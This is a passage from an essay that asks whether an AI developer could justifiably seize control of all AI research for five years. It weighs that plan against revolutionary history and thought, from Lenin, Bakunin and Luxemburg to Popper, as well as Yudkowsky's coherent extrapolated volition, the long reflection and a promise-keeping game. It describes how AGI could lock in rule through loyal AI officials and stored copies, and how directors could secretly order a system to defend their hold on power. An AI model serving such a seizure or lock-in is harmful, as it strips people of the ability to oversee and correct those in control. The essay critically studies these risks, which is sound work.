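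Proportionality requires a revolution to do more good than harm. Philosophers disagree about which goods count. Buchanan argues that it would be odd to leave out benefits to future generations, but critics worry that such calculations are too easy to get wrong or abuse. The case for an AI project would rest mostly on those benefits, so the dispute matters more for AI than for past revolutions.

To meet the condition of having a prospect of success, revolutionaries need a plan for more than toppling the old order, because they sometimes defeat a regime and then find that they cannot keep the peace. The developer has a plan for stopping its rivals but no plan for what replaces its own rule.

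### Acting before anyone has given a mandate

Proper authority is the hardest condition for revolutionaries to meet. A state has a recognised procedure for deciding to go to war, but a revolution typically begins when a small minority takes up arms in the people's name, before the people have had any chance to choose it.

Consent would solve the problem, but it is never unanimous, and it is unclear how the consent of some could entitle anyone to put the rest at risk. Asking people also becomes harder as a tyranny gets worse, because they are afraid to answer. Approval after the event has the same difficulties. Some philosophers appeal to what a rational person would accept, but working that out requires judging whether the revolution meets the other conditions, so the appeal adds nothing to those conditions.

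Revolutionaries may instead claim to represent the people because they are devoted to the common good and able to promote it. The developer's directors would say something similar. But Estlund's objection to rule by experts applies here too, even to people with good intentions. Rival groups could also meet this standard at once, and it gives no way to choose between them.

A constitution could authorise someone in advance to take control, but this does little good if the body that holds the authority also decides when to use it. Turkish law once gave the army the duty of protecting the republic, and the generals cited it to justify their coup in 1980. Parliament rewrote that provision in 2013.

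Buchanan thinks that acting without authority can sometimes be right. He imagines a violent anarchy in which one group can create basic order, but no institution can authorise it or anyone else to do so. The group uses as little coercion as it can, helps to build institutions that could confer authority, and publicly commits to stepping down if those institutions choose someone else. He thinks such a group may use force, and that this can also be true of a group that overthrows an extreme tyranny.

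Buchanan's argument is the one in the literature most useful to the five-year developer, but the developer does not meet its conditions. Governments and international bodies exist, however slowly they work, so the directors could at least ask them for authority. The directors have also set their own date for stepping down, whereas Buchanan's group would step down whenever a legitimate body chose a successor.

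How a group wins power also affects how it rules. American revolutionaries had learned to organise and compromise in colonial legislatures, and used those legislatures to mobilise support fairly peacefully. Russia had little of this in 1917. Small groups of soldiers and strikers acted separately, factions fought one another, and the Bolsheviks won without much practice in leading people who were free to refuse. A company's board is used to directing employees, so its experience is closer to that of the Bolsheviks than that of the American revolutionaries.

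### Lenin's vanguard and Bakunin's prediction

Vladimir Lenin, who led the Bolsheviks, argued in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) that workers left to themselves would form trade unions and bargain for better pay, but would not arrive at socialism. He thought educated people had worked out the theory and had to bring it to them. He wanted a small, centralised party of professional revolutionaries to lead the working class as its vanguard, because he believed they understood its interests better than the workers yet did. He argued that the party had to be secret and that internal elections were impractical, because the tsar's police would arrest its members.

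In *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in hiding in the summer of 1917, Lenin argued that every state is a tool one class uses to hold down another. After a revolution, the workers would have to break up the old state and use a new one, the dictatorship of the proletariat, to hold down the former owners. He expected the new state to need little machinery because a majority would be restraining a minority. Voters could recall any official at any time, and no official would earn more than a worker. Once classes had disappeared, the state would wither away, though Lenin refused to say how long that would take.

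The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had attacked this kind of plan more than forty years earlier. In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), he asked whom the workers would rule once they had become the ruling class. He predicted that the real rulers would be a small minority of workers, who would stop being workers as soon as they took office and would look down on everyone else. He thought that being sincere and well-read socialists would make them worse, because people who believe they possess a science of society see no reason to consult the ignorant. He also predicted that they would console themselves with the thought that their dictatorship was temporary.

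Karl Marx copied out long passages of Bakunin's *Statism and Anarchy* in 1874 and 1875 and wrote angry replies between them. These notes were published in 1926 as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*. Bakunin claimed that workers who take office are no longer workers. Marx answered that a factory owner does not stop being a capitalist when he joins the town council. He also pointed to the manager of a workers' cooperative, who runs the business without dominating anyone. He argued that the meaning of an election depends on the economic position of the voters, so once classes were gone, administration would be ordinary business and would give nobody power over anyone else.

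The comparison with the factory owner fails because he still owns his factory while he sits on the council, whereas a worker who becomes a minister leaves his old job and is paid by the state. The members of a cooperative can dismiss their manager, who has no police force to stop them. Marx assumed, and Bakunin disputed, that political power comes from economic class and would vanish with it.

Soviet history went largely as Bakunin predicted. Even Leon Trotsky, who had led the revolution alongside Lenin, described a privileged caste of officials in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937), though he argued that they were not a new class, since they did not own the factories. Marx's defenders can fairly say that Russia did not test his theory, because in his notes he required industrial workers to make up at least an important part of the population, and about four-fifths of Russians were peasants.

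The dispute changes if AI does most of the work, because the developer's directors would then control the machines that produce abundance. On Marx's own theory, that would make them a ruling class from the first day, even if they promised that this abundance would make class conflict pointless and leave nobody with reason to fear their rule.

### The Constituent Assembly

Before they took power, the Bolsheviks demanded an elected assembly to write Russia's constitution, and attacked the Provisional Government for delaying it. They overthrew that government on 7 November 1917. At first they called their own government provisional until the assembly met, and they let the election go ahead on 25 November.

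The Bolsheviks lost the election. Lenin (1919) later used returns from 54 of the 79 constituencies, which gave the Bolsheviks 25% of the vote, the Socialist Revolutionaries, Mensheviks and similar parties 62%, and the parties of landowners and business 13%. In fuller counts, the Bolsheviks won about 23% and the Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mostly from peasants, about 38%.

In December, Lenin argued that a republic of soviets, the councils of workers, soldiers and peasants, was a higher form of democracy than a parliament. He also complained that the Socialist Revolutionaries had drawn up their candidate lists before their party split and its left wing joined the Bolsheviks in government. As a result, peasants who supported the left wing had often elected its opponents. Historians accept that this distorted the result, though nobody can say by how much.

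The Assembly met in Petrograd on 18 January 1918, with armed guards throughout the building. Soldiers had already fired on a crowd marching in support of the Assembly. The delegates refused by 237 votes to 136 to endorse the new government's decrees, and the Bolsheviks and their allies walked out. About thirteen hours into the session, the commander of the guard told the chairman that his men were tired and everyone should go home. The government did not let the delegates back in.

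The soviets' Central Executive Committee then dissolved the Assembly, with only two members voting against and five abstaining. In his draft of the decree, Lenin (1918) argued that what was left of the Assembly could serve only as a screen for counter-revolution. According to press reports collected in *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* (1918), some of those present shouted "Dictator" as he rose to defend the decision.

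Many Bolsheviks had probably meant their promise. They broke it when keeping it would have meant losing power, and by then they had a partly correct argument that the body they had promised to obey did not represent the people. A developer that had promised to hand over control to an international assembly could easily find similar faults in it once it met. Some countries would have rigged their elections, and others would have chosen their delegates before the facts about AI were widely known.

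Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary who admired the Bolsheviks, answered their argument in *The Russian Revolution*, which she wrote in a German prison later in 1918. She accepted that the Assembly was out of date, so she called for new elections at once. Lenin had offered new elections, but only if the Assembly first recognised Soviet power. Trotsky went further and concluded that elected bodies in general were too slow for a revolution. Luxemburg replied that parliaments keep responding to public pressure after they are elected. England's Long Parliament, for example, began by addressing the king on its knees and ended by abolishing the monarchy.

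Luxemburg's deeper objection was that nobody knew how to build socialism. A party programme could list what to abolish, but only experience could show which of the thousands of practical measures that had to follow would work. She wrote that a government could tear down the old order by decree but could not build the new one that way. She valued freedom for "the one who thinks differently" mainly because a government that closes newspapers and ends elections stops hearing about its mistakes. Without that freedom, she predicted, a dozen leaders would rule and occasionally invite selected workers to applaud them.

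Luxemburg thought world war and German occupation had forced harsh measures on the Bolsheviks, and that the real danger began when they presented those measures as a model for others. Sungur Savran argues in *Rosa Luxemburg and the Russian Revolution* that she changed her mind on the main points once revolution reached Germany. Scholars still dispute this, but her argument about mistakes is no weaker if she later abandoned it.

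Her distinction fits the developer's plan closely. The directors might be able to stop every rival AI project by decree, but they could not decree a good political order for the world. A defender could reply that a superintelligent adviser would foresee which measures would fail, so its owner would not need newspapers and elections to find out. Such foresight would help with questions of fact, but less where people disagree about what counts as failure. The adviser could ask people for their views, but after ending public life, the directors would no longer face public pressure to act on answers they disliked.

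### Trotsky and Dewey on means

By 1938 Stalin had exiled Trotsky and was shooting most of the other old Bolsheviks. Many on the left concluded that Bolshevism had led to this because it taught that the end justifies the means. Trotsky answered from Mexico in *Their Morals and Ours*. The American philosopher John Dewey, who had led an inquiry that cleared Trotsky of the Moscow trial charges, replied the same year.

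Trotsky accepted that only an end can justify a means, but added that the end needs justifying too. An end is justified if it increases humanity's power over nature and abolishes people's power over one another. A means is permissible if it actually leads to that end. This standard is stricter than the slogan "the end justifies the means" because it rules out any cruelty that doesn't help achieve the end. In *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, Di Basilio defends him by pointing out that his critics also accept otherwise forbidden means when these serve their own ends. For example, governments that condemn killing still send armies to war.

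In a passage that Workers Vanguard reprints, Trotsky also rejects any attempt to "make the masses happy without their participation" and any method that replaces their faith in themselves with worship of leaders. By that standard he would have to reject the five-year developer's plan, whatever good it did. Yet in the same pamphlet he took full responsibility for a 1919 decree that let the Red Army take officers' relatives hostage. His test allowed this because he was sure it had served the revolution.

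Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, but objected that Trotsky had not examined the consequences. The word "end" can mean either what a policy actually brings about or what its supporters intend when they adopt it. If the intended result is splendid enough, they stop checking the actual one. Anyone who took Trotsky's test seriously would list the possible ways of liberating humanity, without deciding beforehand which was right, and study the consequences of each.

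Trotsky instead deduced his means from a law of history. He believed that class struggle drives all social development, so it had to be the way to liberation, and he saw no need to compare it with other means. Dewey likened this to a doctor deducing the only possible treatment from a general law of biology and never checking whether patients recover. He argued that Trotsky had not shown class struggle to be the right means, though he did not claim it was the wrong one. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* likewise takes Dewey's main objection to be that Trotsky chose class struggle in advance.

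Yudkowsky makes a similar deduction in his case for a pivotal act. He rules out weaker measures as a group, based on general claims about AI and competition. Dewey would ask what seizing the world's AI would probably cause, including wars, imitators and a ruler who stays in power, and would compare that with the probable results of treaties and inspections.

Yudkowsky's defenders have a better excuse than Trotsky did for not testing their theory against experience. By 1938 Trotsky had twenty years of Soviet history to examine, while nobody can run a trial of human extinction. But people have often taken control in an emergency and promised to give it back, so Yudkowsky's defenders can still check whether such rulers kept that promise.

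### Popper and Berlin

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who had briefly been a communist as a teenager, generalised the criticism in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted the utopian engineer, who plans an ideal society and then gathers whatever power is needed to build it, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for society's worst present evil, tries a limited remedy, and changes it if it fails.

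Popper thought the utopian method would defeat itself even under well-meaning rulers. Rebuilding a whole society requires a few people to hold great power for a long time, and many others will object to the disruption. The rulers have to ignore unreasonable complaints to get anything done, but in silencing those they also silence reasonable ones, so they cannot find out whether the plan is working. They also cannot tell which change caused which result when everything changes at once. The work takes so long that their successors may no longer want the same ideal.

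A defender of the developer can reply that stopping a dangerous AI project is piecemeal engineering, because it targets an urgent evil and requires no plan for an ideal society. Popper's method also depends on surviving one's mistakes, which may be impossible with superintelligence. This reply works for a single narrow intervention, but much less well for five years of control over all AI research, which the directors could not first try on a small scale. Popper accepted violent revolution only against a tyranny that made peaceful reform impossible, and only to create a state that allowed such reform. The developer would mostly be acting against countries where peaceful reform is already possible.

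Isaiah Berlin, who saw the Russian revolution as a child in Petrograd, was more concerned with the harm done in pursuit of an ideal. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that people who believe in a perfect final society will think no sacrifice too great for it. But such a society cannot exist, because liberty, equality, mercy and other real goods conflict, and no society can have all of them in full. The sacrifices certainly kill people, but they never bring about the perfect society, and rulers get used to asking for more.

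An invented example shows how this can happen to people who calculate honestly. Suppose a revolution kills a million people a year. Its leaders think there is a 50% chance that their plan can work. If it can, it has a 10% chance each year of producing a society that saves 100 million lives. The expected gain in the first year is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 million, or 5 million lives, so they go ahead. After each failure they correctly become less confident that the plan can work, but the expected gain in the coming year stays above a million lives until the plan has failed 21 times and killed 21 million people. If success would save more lives, they would continue for longer, and if it would secure the whole future of humanity, they might never stop.

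Defenders can answer that all prudent policy accepts definite losses for uncertain benefits, as when a city pays for a flood barrier it may never need. The developer's system also kills nobody, so Berlin's argument is a weak objection to a short intervention. It is stronger if the directors keep asking for another year, each time saying that safety is almost achieved.

### Seizing power without followers

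Like Lenin's vanguard, the developer's directors would claim to understand the situation better than the people they acted for, and would call their rule temporary. They would have better excuses than the vanguard did, since they want to prevent a disaster rather than remake humanity, and may be able to do it without bloodshed. The largest difference is that they might not need millions of people to cooperate with them, as Lenin did, because AI systems could do the work of soldiers, clerks and farmers.

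A developer that needed no recruits would have no reason to threaten people into joining, so in one way its seizure of AI would be easier to justify than a revolution. Revolutionaries have to persuade people to take large personal risks for a cause that will succeed or fail whatever any one of them does. Most people reasonably decline, so revolutionary movements have often used threats to make them join, and governments have used threats to stop them. Buchanan describes the result as an arms race in which both sides terrorise the people they claim to protect.

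But needing followers also gives a movement some evidence that people want what it offers. This evidence is limited, because studies of civil wars find that people mostly support whichever side controls the place where they live. Still, when volunteers risk their lives before a movement controls anything, they show that somebody outside the leadership believes in it. The developer could win without this evidence, because it wouldn't need to persuade anyone outside its own staff.

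Dependence on others also limited the Bolsheviks after they closed the Assembly. On their second day in power they had decreed that peasants could take over the landlords' estates, a policy of the rival Socialist Revolutionaries, because they could not have held the countryside without it. For the next three years they fed the cities by seizing grain. Peasants responded by sowing less and then by revolting, and in March 1921 the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had helped bring the Bolsheviks to power, mutinied. The Red Army crushed the mutiny, but that same month Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax and let peasants sell their remaining grain.

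By then Russians had lost their elections and most of their newspapers, but they could still force their rulers to drop a disastrous policy by refusing to grow food. If machines grew the food and guarded the bases, the directors could continue such a policy for as long as they believed in it.

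## Whether plans for the aftermath can wait

The Bolsheviks took power without a detailed plan for a socialist economy, partly because Karl Marx had refused on principle to write one. Some people who would take control of transformative AI also recommend putting off detailed plans for the aftermath. Their reasons are mostly better than Marx's, but their plans depend heavily on whoever holds power in the meantime.

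### Marx and the cook-shops of the future

In the *Afterword to the Second German Edition* of *Capital* (1873), Marx mocked a French review that had reproached him for analysing facts instead of writing recipes for "the cook-shops of the future". Earlier socialists had written detailed plans of this kind. Charles Fourier gave an hour-by-hour timetable for the members of his ideal communities, and Robert Owen set out divorce procedures with cooling-off periods. Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels objected to writing such plans at all. Engels thought that socialists could say the divide between town and country must end, but that they became utopian once they prescribed how.

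Leopold, in *On Marxian Utopophobia*, finds three arguments behind this refusal: blueprints are undemocratic, impossible and unnecessary. He rejects all of them.

Blueprints might be undemocratic, because the people who will live in a new society should design it themselves. Leopold replies that having a blueprint doesn't take away anyone's choices, just as a tourist with a guidebook can still skip the Eiffel Tower. This reply is weaker if the planner also controls the world's most powerful AI, since people could not opt out of whatever the five-year developer's directors had decided to build. But that is a reason to let other people write and amend the plan rather than to go without one, which would leave the directors even freer to do as they liked.

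Marx argued in 1881 that socialists could not plan what to do after taking power. Dutch socialists wanted an international congress to discuss which laws to pass first, and Marx told their leader, Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis, that the answer would depend entirely on circumstances nobody could yet know. Before 1789, he wrote, no one in France had the least idea how the middle class would put its demands into practice. Leopold accepts that nobody can predict such things accurately, but argues that a plan can be useful without being accurate. People plan their careers and families fifteen years ahead, even though a death or an unexpected job offer may change those plans.

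The claim that blueprints are unnecessary comes from Marx's theory of history. He thought a new society grows inside the old one, so revolutionaries, like midwives, have to deliver it but not design it. G. A. Cohen, in *Hegel in Marx*, traces this to Hegel's idea that a problem, once fully developed, contains its own solution. Cohen thinks the idea is false and has done a great deal of damage. People who are certain that a solution will emerge don't prepare for hard choices, and they neglect what they are trying to build. He adds that socialists also need blueprints to win support, because most people reasonably prefer a flawed system they know to one they don't. Leopold points out that Marx and Engels never explained what would design the new society if people did not.

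A developer that expects a superintelligence to work out the aftermath can reply to Leopold that the superintelligence could be the designer. But someone would still have to tell it what to aim for and whose objections to heed, and those instructions would make up much of a plan for the aftermath.

### Ending the danger first

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made probably the strongest case for deferral in 2022. He agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes. But like Yudkowsky, he thinks that whoever happens to be at the frontier may have to prevent the catastrophe. In his view, they should then avoid shaping the future themselves and leave the larger questions to some healthy process that allows people's morals to keep developing.

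Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their values permanent two thousand years ago. Our descendants may find some of our values as appalling as we find some of the Romans'. He therefore opposes settling everything at once by a vote of all humanity, which would preserve the mistakes of today's majority.

Deferral has practical advantages too. People who expect to die within months are unlikely to write a good constitution. Rivals who could agree to stop a dangerous project might disagree about how to share the wealth that safe AI would bring, so raising that subject early could prevent the agreement. Work on the aftermath may also be wasted. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) compared arguments about what a friendly AI should do to planning the victory party before the revolution, because the designers' wishes make no difference until they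 can build an AI that follows them. But in the same passage he observed that most revolutions that succeed then fail at "being nice".

Soares expects a good handover. He argues that only unusually competent and sane people could solve alignment, that such people are also more likely to want to give the power away, and that the serious alignment researchers he knows are all trying to avoid deciding the future themselves. This is some evidence about researchers, but a company's directors decide what it does, and they may have been chosen for different qualities. It is also not obvious that people who are good at controlling an AI will be good at giving up control of it.

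His plan also assumes that a group can end the danger without making lasting decisions. But the group would have to decide who may keep powerful computers and choose a process for settling the larger questions. Its choice of process would influence every later decision and could determine many of them, even if the process looked neutral. For example, an assembly with one vote per country would give Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people as much say as India's 1.4 billion, whereas a worldwide popular vote would give Tuvalu almost none.

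### Letting an AI work out what people would want

Yudkowsky's own proposal was to give the question to the AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone. The AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where the results agree. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people could cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%, so a simple majority would not decide the outcome.

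The AI would need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose it predicts with 80% confidence that our distant descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. It should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut itself down.

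This form of deferral is demanding because the builders have to get the procedure right before they switch the AI on. They decide whose minds it will model, how far to extrapolate them, and how much agreement is enough. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* would have the AI model only people alive at the time, and recommends the scheme only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to complicated targets. A builder who tried it with less confidence could end up with an AI that enforced a faulty model of everyone's wishes.

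The scheme also relies on the builders to start it and then leave it alone. If they looked at the results first and kept the right to reject them, the AI would carry out only the human wishes they approved of. If the AI shut itself down because people's wishes did not agree, the directors would still hold decisive power and have no other plan.

A ruler could not claim the same authority by guessing what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky warns that people are bad at such guesses and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good, so they should go no further than the other person would readily agree to. He says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Fred would have just as much reason to doubt the politician's AI unless he could check what the politician had told it to do.

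### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that people themselves work out what is valuable before humanity takes irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies. Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then spend a long period, the "long reflection", doing this thinking. Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

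The long reflection is attractive because nobody needs to know the right answer now. But somebody has to keep the peace during the discussion and stop impatient groups from acting before it ends. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that this would take something close to a world government. Many small choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to undo, so preventing irreversible change would mean controlling far more than a few dangerous technologies. After centuries of this, people might come to think the world should stay static, and if ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it forever.

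His objection is strong against a ban on all irreversible change. A narrower ban would prohibit only a few acts, such as launching ships to claim other stars, and would let languages, religions and economies keep changing. Some of those changes would also be permanent, but such changes have always happened without anyone's permission, and few people would want a police force that could prevent them.

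The length of the reflection is a further problem. If the authority protecting it had only a 0.1% chance each year of collapsing or abandoning its task, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.999 to the thousandth power) and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten thousand. A 90% chance of lasting ten thousand years would require an annual failure rate of about one in 95,000. No human government has come near that reliability, and one that did would be almost impossible to remove if it turned bad.

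MacAskill now thinks that superintelligent help could make the reflection much shorter, which would reduce this problem. The participants' own flaws may be a bigger problem. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realise how bad they are, so they would need a long process of self-correction, which might fail. If that is right, more time would help only if it made them better at noticing their mistakes.

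### How early choices could become permanent

Plans for the aftermath can safely wait only if the interim arrangement can end. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Past regimes eventually stopped pursuing their founders' aims because founders died, successors reinterpreted the rules, officials turned disloyal or rivals invaded. AGI could remove each of these causes. An institution could store many digital copies of a detailed description of its values, or of an AI that holds them, and use the copies to correct errors in any one of them. It could use loyal AI systems as its officials, and if it also had overwhelming military power, no outsider could overthrow it.

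One possible weakness is that an AI's values may be spread through many habits of thought, as a person's seem to be, so they could shift as it learns. The institution could guard against this by storing the original AI and putting hard questions to a fresh copy. That sounds workable, but nobody has built an AI whose loyalty they could guarantee even for a year.

Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it would happen, but even the possibility weakens the case for waiting. Provisional orders used to weaken with time whether or not their rulers wanted them to, so a bad choice about the aftermath could usually be reconsidered. With AGI, it could be reconsidered only if whoever held control allowed it or someone had arranged for it beforehand. The same technology could protect either a long reflection or the five-year developer's board.

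### Iraq after the invasion

Early choices can also persist without advanced technology, as they did in Iraq. President George W. Bush asked for a war plan in November 2001, and his generals spent sixteen months revising it before the invasion began in March 2003. Their troops took Baghdad in about three weeks. But Bush did not set up the office that was supposed to run the country afterwards until January 2003, two months before the invasion.

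American officials had thought about the aftermath. The State Department's Future of Iraq Project brought Iraqi exiles together and produced thirteen volumes of advice, but these did not amount to a plan that anyone could carry out. *After Saddam*, a 2008 RAND Corporation review, found that the government's planning rested on optimistic assumptions. Officials expected Iraqis to welcome the troops and the ministries to keep working under new leaders, and they prepared no serious alternative in case they were wrong. They did prepare for mass displacement and oil field fires, which mostly did not happen.

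Looters stripped 17 of Baghdad's 23 ministries within weeks. In March, Bush had approved proposals to keep much of the regular Iraqi army and to remove only the top members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party. In May, less than two weeks after he arrived, the new American administrator, Paul Bremer, barred far more party members from public jobs and dissolved the army. Bremer has argued that the army had already gone home. But his order initially left hundreds of thousands of trained soldiers without pay, and some joined the insurgency.

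*Hard Lessons* (2009), by the American inspector general for Iraq reconstruction, blamed disjointed planning before the war and found that the US government had no established structure for running such an operation. The British inquiry led by John Chilcot reported in 2016 that preparations for the aftermath had been "wholly inadequate". It found that hindsight was not needed to see this, because officials had identified the risks of internal conflict and Iranian interference before the invasion.

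In July 2003 the occupiers appointed a Governing Council of 25 Iraqis, balanced by sect and ethnicity. The council was temporary, but Iraqi politicians still share out the highest offices in a similar way, with a Kurdish president, a Shia prime minister and a Sunni speaker of parliament. Exiled opposition groups had already used such quotas in the 1990s, but the Americans helped make them the normal way of forming a government, even though they were supposedly leaving Iraqis to decide the matter later.

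The failed occupation of Iraq cannot show by itself that planning works, because many Iraqis would have resisted foreign rule however well the Americans had prepared. The US Army began training administrators in 1942 and its occupation of Germany went far better, but Germany had surrendered completely and differed from Iraq in many other ways. Iraq is better evidence of what planners need. The Americans had plenty of documents about the aftermath, but they had not settled who would make the decisions and had no fallback if their assumptions failed.

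A superintelligent adviser might not have helped either, because officials had not acted on the warnings they received. Directors who were sure the world would thank them might not ask their own adviser what to do if the world didn't.

### Viatopia

If a complete plan is unwise and having no plan is dangerous, a planner could describe only the next stage. MacAskill takes this approach with viatopia in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (Forethought, 2026). He thinks humanity can identify a good position to be in before it knows where it wants to go, just as a teenager who has no career in mind can still see that a good education will help.

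MacAskill's exact definition is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge it today. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify, since its expected value is 60% of the guaranteed outcome's if extinction is worth 0. That is an odd result for a supposedly safe waystation. For people who reject expected-value calculations, he suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of a terrible one, which seems closer to what most people would want.

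MacAskill presents viatopia as an alternative to both utopianism and the piecemeal engineering that Popper recommended. Utopians have repeatedly designed ideal societies that later generations found horrible. Piecemeal reformers avoid this, but he doubts that they could set priorities if superintelligence brought many enormous problems at once. For example, they would have no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

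MacAskill offers a provisional list of what a viatopia might contain. He borrows from John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. MacAskill adds that, to help it steer, a society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

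A competent dictator could provide nearly everything in the first group. Only the conditions about argument and decision-making would rule out a dictator, and they are the vaguest on the list. The list also includes both arrangements that are hard to overturn and a future that stays open, which can conflict. For example, a constitution that nobody could amend would be very stable, but it would prevent any future that required a different one.

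One reader of the essay objected that "we" cannot agree on anything important, so expecting a consensus on viatopia is utopian. The objection has some merit, but people who disagree about the good life can often agree on a procedure, as members of rival parties do when they accept an election result. People would need to agree on less for MacAskill's viatopia than for a utopia. They could leave the ultimate aims for later, but would have to say in advance how a society will choose among them.

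Scott Alexander makes a more practical argument against waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which presents a scenario called AI 2040: Plan A. He thinks "in order to regulate or react, you need to know what you're aiming for". If a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, he wants people to ask where it would eventually lead. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready gets to shape the future.

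Alexander's claim is too strong for the simplest emergencies. Governments can shut down a runaway AI without agreeing on the future of work. But if directors had to decide for five years who could use AI, they would need some idea of how society should live. Friedman's point applies to the directors too, because in a crisis their hurried ideas might be the only plan available.

### Which decisions can wait

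The aftermath involves many decisions, and it makes little sense to defer all of them or none. For each one, it helps to ask whether people could reverse it later, whether waiting will bring better information, and whether whoever holds power will by then stand to gain from a particular answer.

Suppose that people who settle an irreversible question today have a 60% chance of getting it right, and would have a 90% chance after ten years of study. Let h be the chance that the holder of power will still allow them a fair decision in ten years. If the holder would otherwise impose a bad answer, waiting gives them a

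0.9h

chance of getting it right, which is better than 60% only if h is above two thirds. For a question that doesn't affect the holder, such as which calendar to use on Mars, h may be close to 1, and people should wait. For a question about the holder's own powers, it could be far lower. Soares concentrates on the gain from 60% to 90%, and his critics are mostly worried about h.

If people can reverse a decision, they can adopt a provisional answer now and improve it later. If they can't, and the holder's interests are likely to change, they can decide early who will settle the question and forbid the irreversible step until it is settled.

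The division of resources in space is a good example. A division on paper is easy to change, but ships travelling at close to the speed of light would be very hard to recall or overtake, so permission to launch may settle who gets a distant galaxy. People will certainly learn more about what is out there and what they would want to do with it. Waiting a century would also lose very little, only 0.00001% of the value of space in the earlier example, in which a delay of ten million years lost 1%.

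These answers favour waiting, but the holder's interests are a reason to act early. Today almost nobody expects to own a galaxy, so people could bargain over the rules without knowing who would gain. Once one company or country could send the ships, it would have a reason to insist that whoever arrived first could keep what they found. Something similar has happened on a small scale. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, states agreed not to claim the Moon or any other celestial body. In 2015, when American companies were hoping to mine asteroids, Congress gave them ownership of whatever they extracted.

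So people can leave the division for later, but before the transition they should agree that nobody may make permanent claims until a body representing more than the holder has approved a division. They should also agree on how to choose that body's members. Alexander mentions that Plan A moved its discussion of how to auction galaxies out of the main text because policymakers might find it too strange. That is understandable, but if nobody discusses the auction until the transition is over, it would favour whoever had become richest by then.

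Deciding who may change the AI's instructions is more urgent. Whoever can change them can also tell the AI to ignore everyone else, so a single use of that power could be irreversible. More research will show how reliably AI systems follow instructions and how to detect tampering, but it is much less likely to show that one company's board should have the last word, because that is mostly a question about who has the right to decide. The directors might accept a limit on their power while a rival could still win, because the limit would bind the rival too. Once the system was powerful enough to protect its owners from everyone else, the limit would restrict only them, and they would have less reason to accept it.

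On all three counts, people should decide before the transition who must agree to any change in the AI's instructions, and make sure that whoever controls the AI cannot alter that requirement alone. They don't have to write the final instructions in advance, and doing so would risk the kind of lock-in that Soares fears.

One good reason to leave the developer some freedom is that early systems will have faults, and waiting for several governments to approve a repair could be dangerous. Yudkowsky distinguishes between preventing things and bringing them about. On that basis, the developer could be allowed to stop the system immediately on its own, but need other people's agreement to give it a new aim. A repair can change what a system aims for, so the boundary would sometimes be unclear, and someone outside the company would have to be able to inspect the repair soon afterwards.

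The developer that plans to give up control after five years has published the date but no rule about who may change its system's instructions. On the first day, its directors could order the system to defend them after that date, and they would not have to tell anyone outside the company.

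## Whether power taken for a limited purpose is given back

The directors may sincerely intend to leave after five years. But in the fifth year they will already have the power, so their choice will differ from the one they face now. Aschenbrenner's offer to China raised the same commitment problem, and a small game shows how it works.

### A promise in two stages

In the first stage, governments either accept the developer's promise or resist while they still can. If they accept, the second stage comes five years later, when the directors hand over power or keep it. Suppose that keeping power is worth 10 to the directors, handing it over and retiring safely is worth 4, and losing it by force is worth −10. If p is the chance that somebody forces them out for staying, then staying is worth

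10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

The directors do better by leaving only if this is less than 4, so p has to be above 30%.

If nobody can remove the directors, p is 0, staying is worth 10, and they stay. Governments can work this out in advance, and if they think indefinite rule by the directors would be worse than a fight now, they will resist, even if the directors meant to leave. If p is 40%, staying is worth only 2, so the directors leave and governments can safely accept their promise. Outside enforcers, such as an army, a court or a foreign donor, can therefore make a promise believable without ever carrying out their threat.

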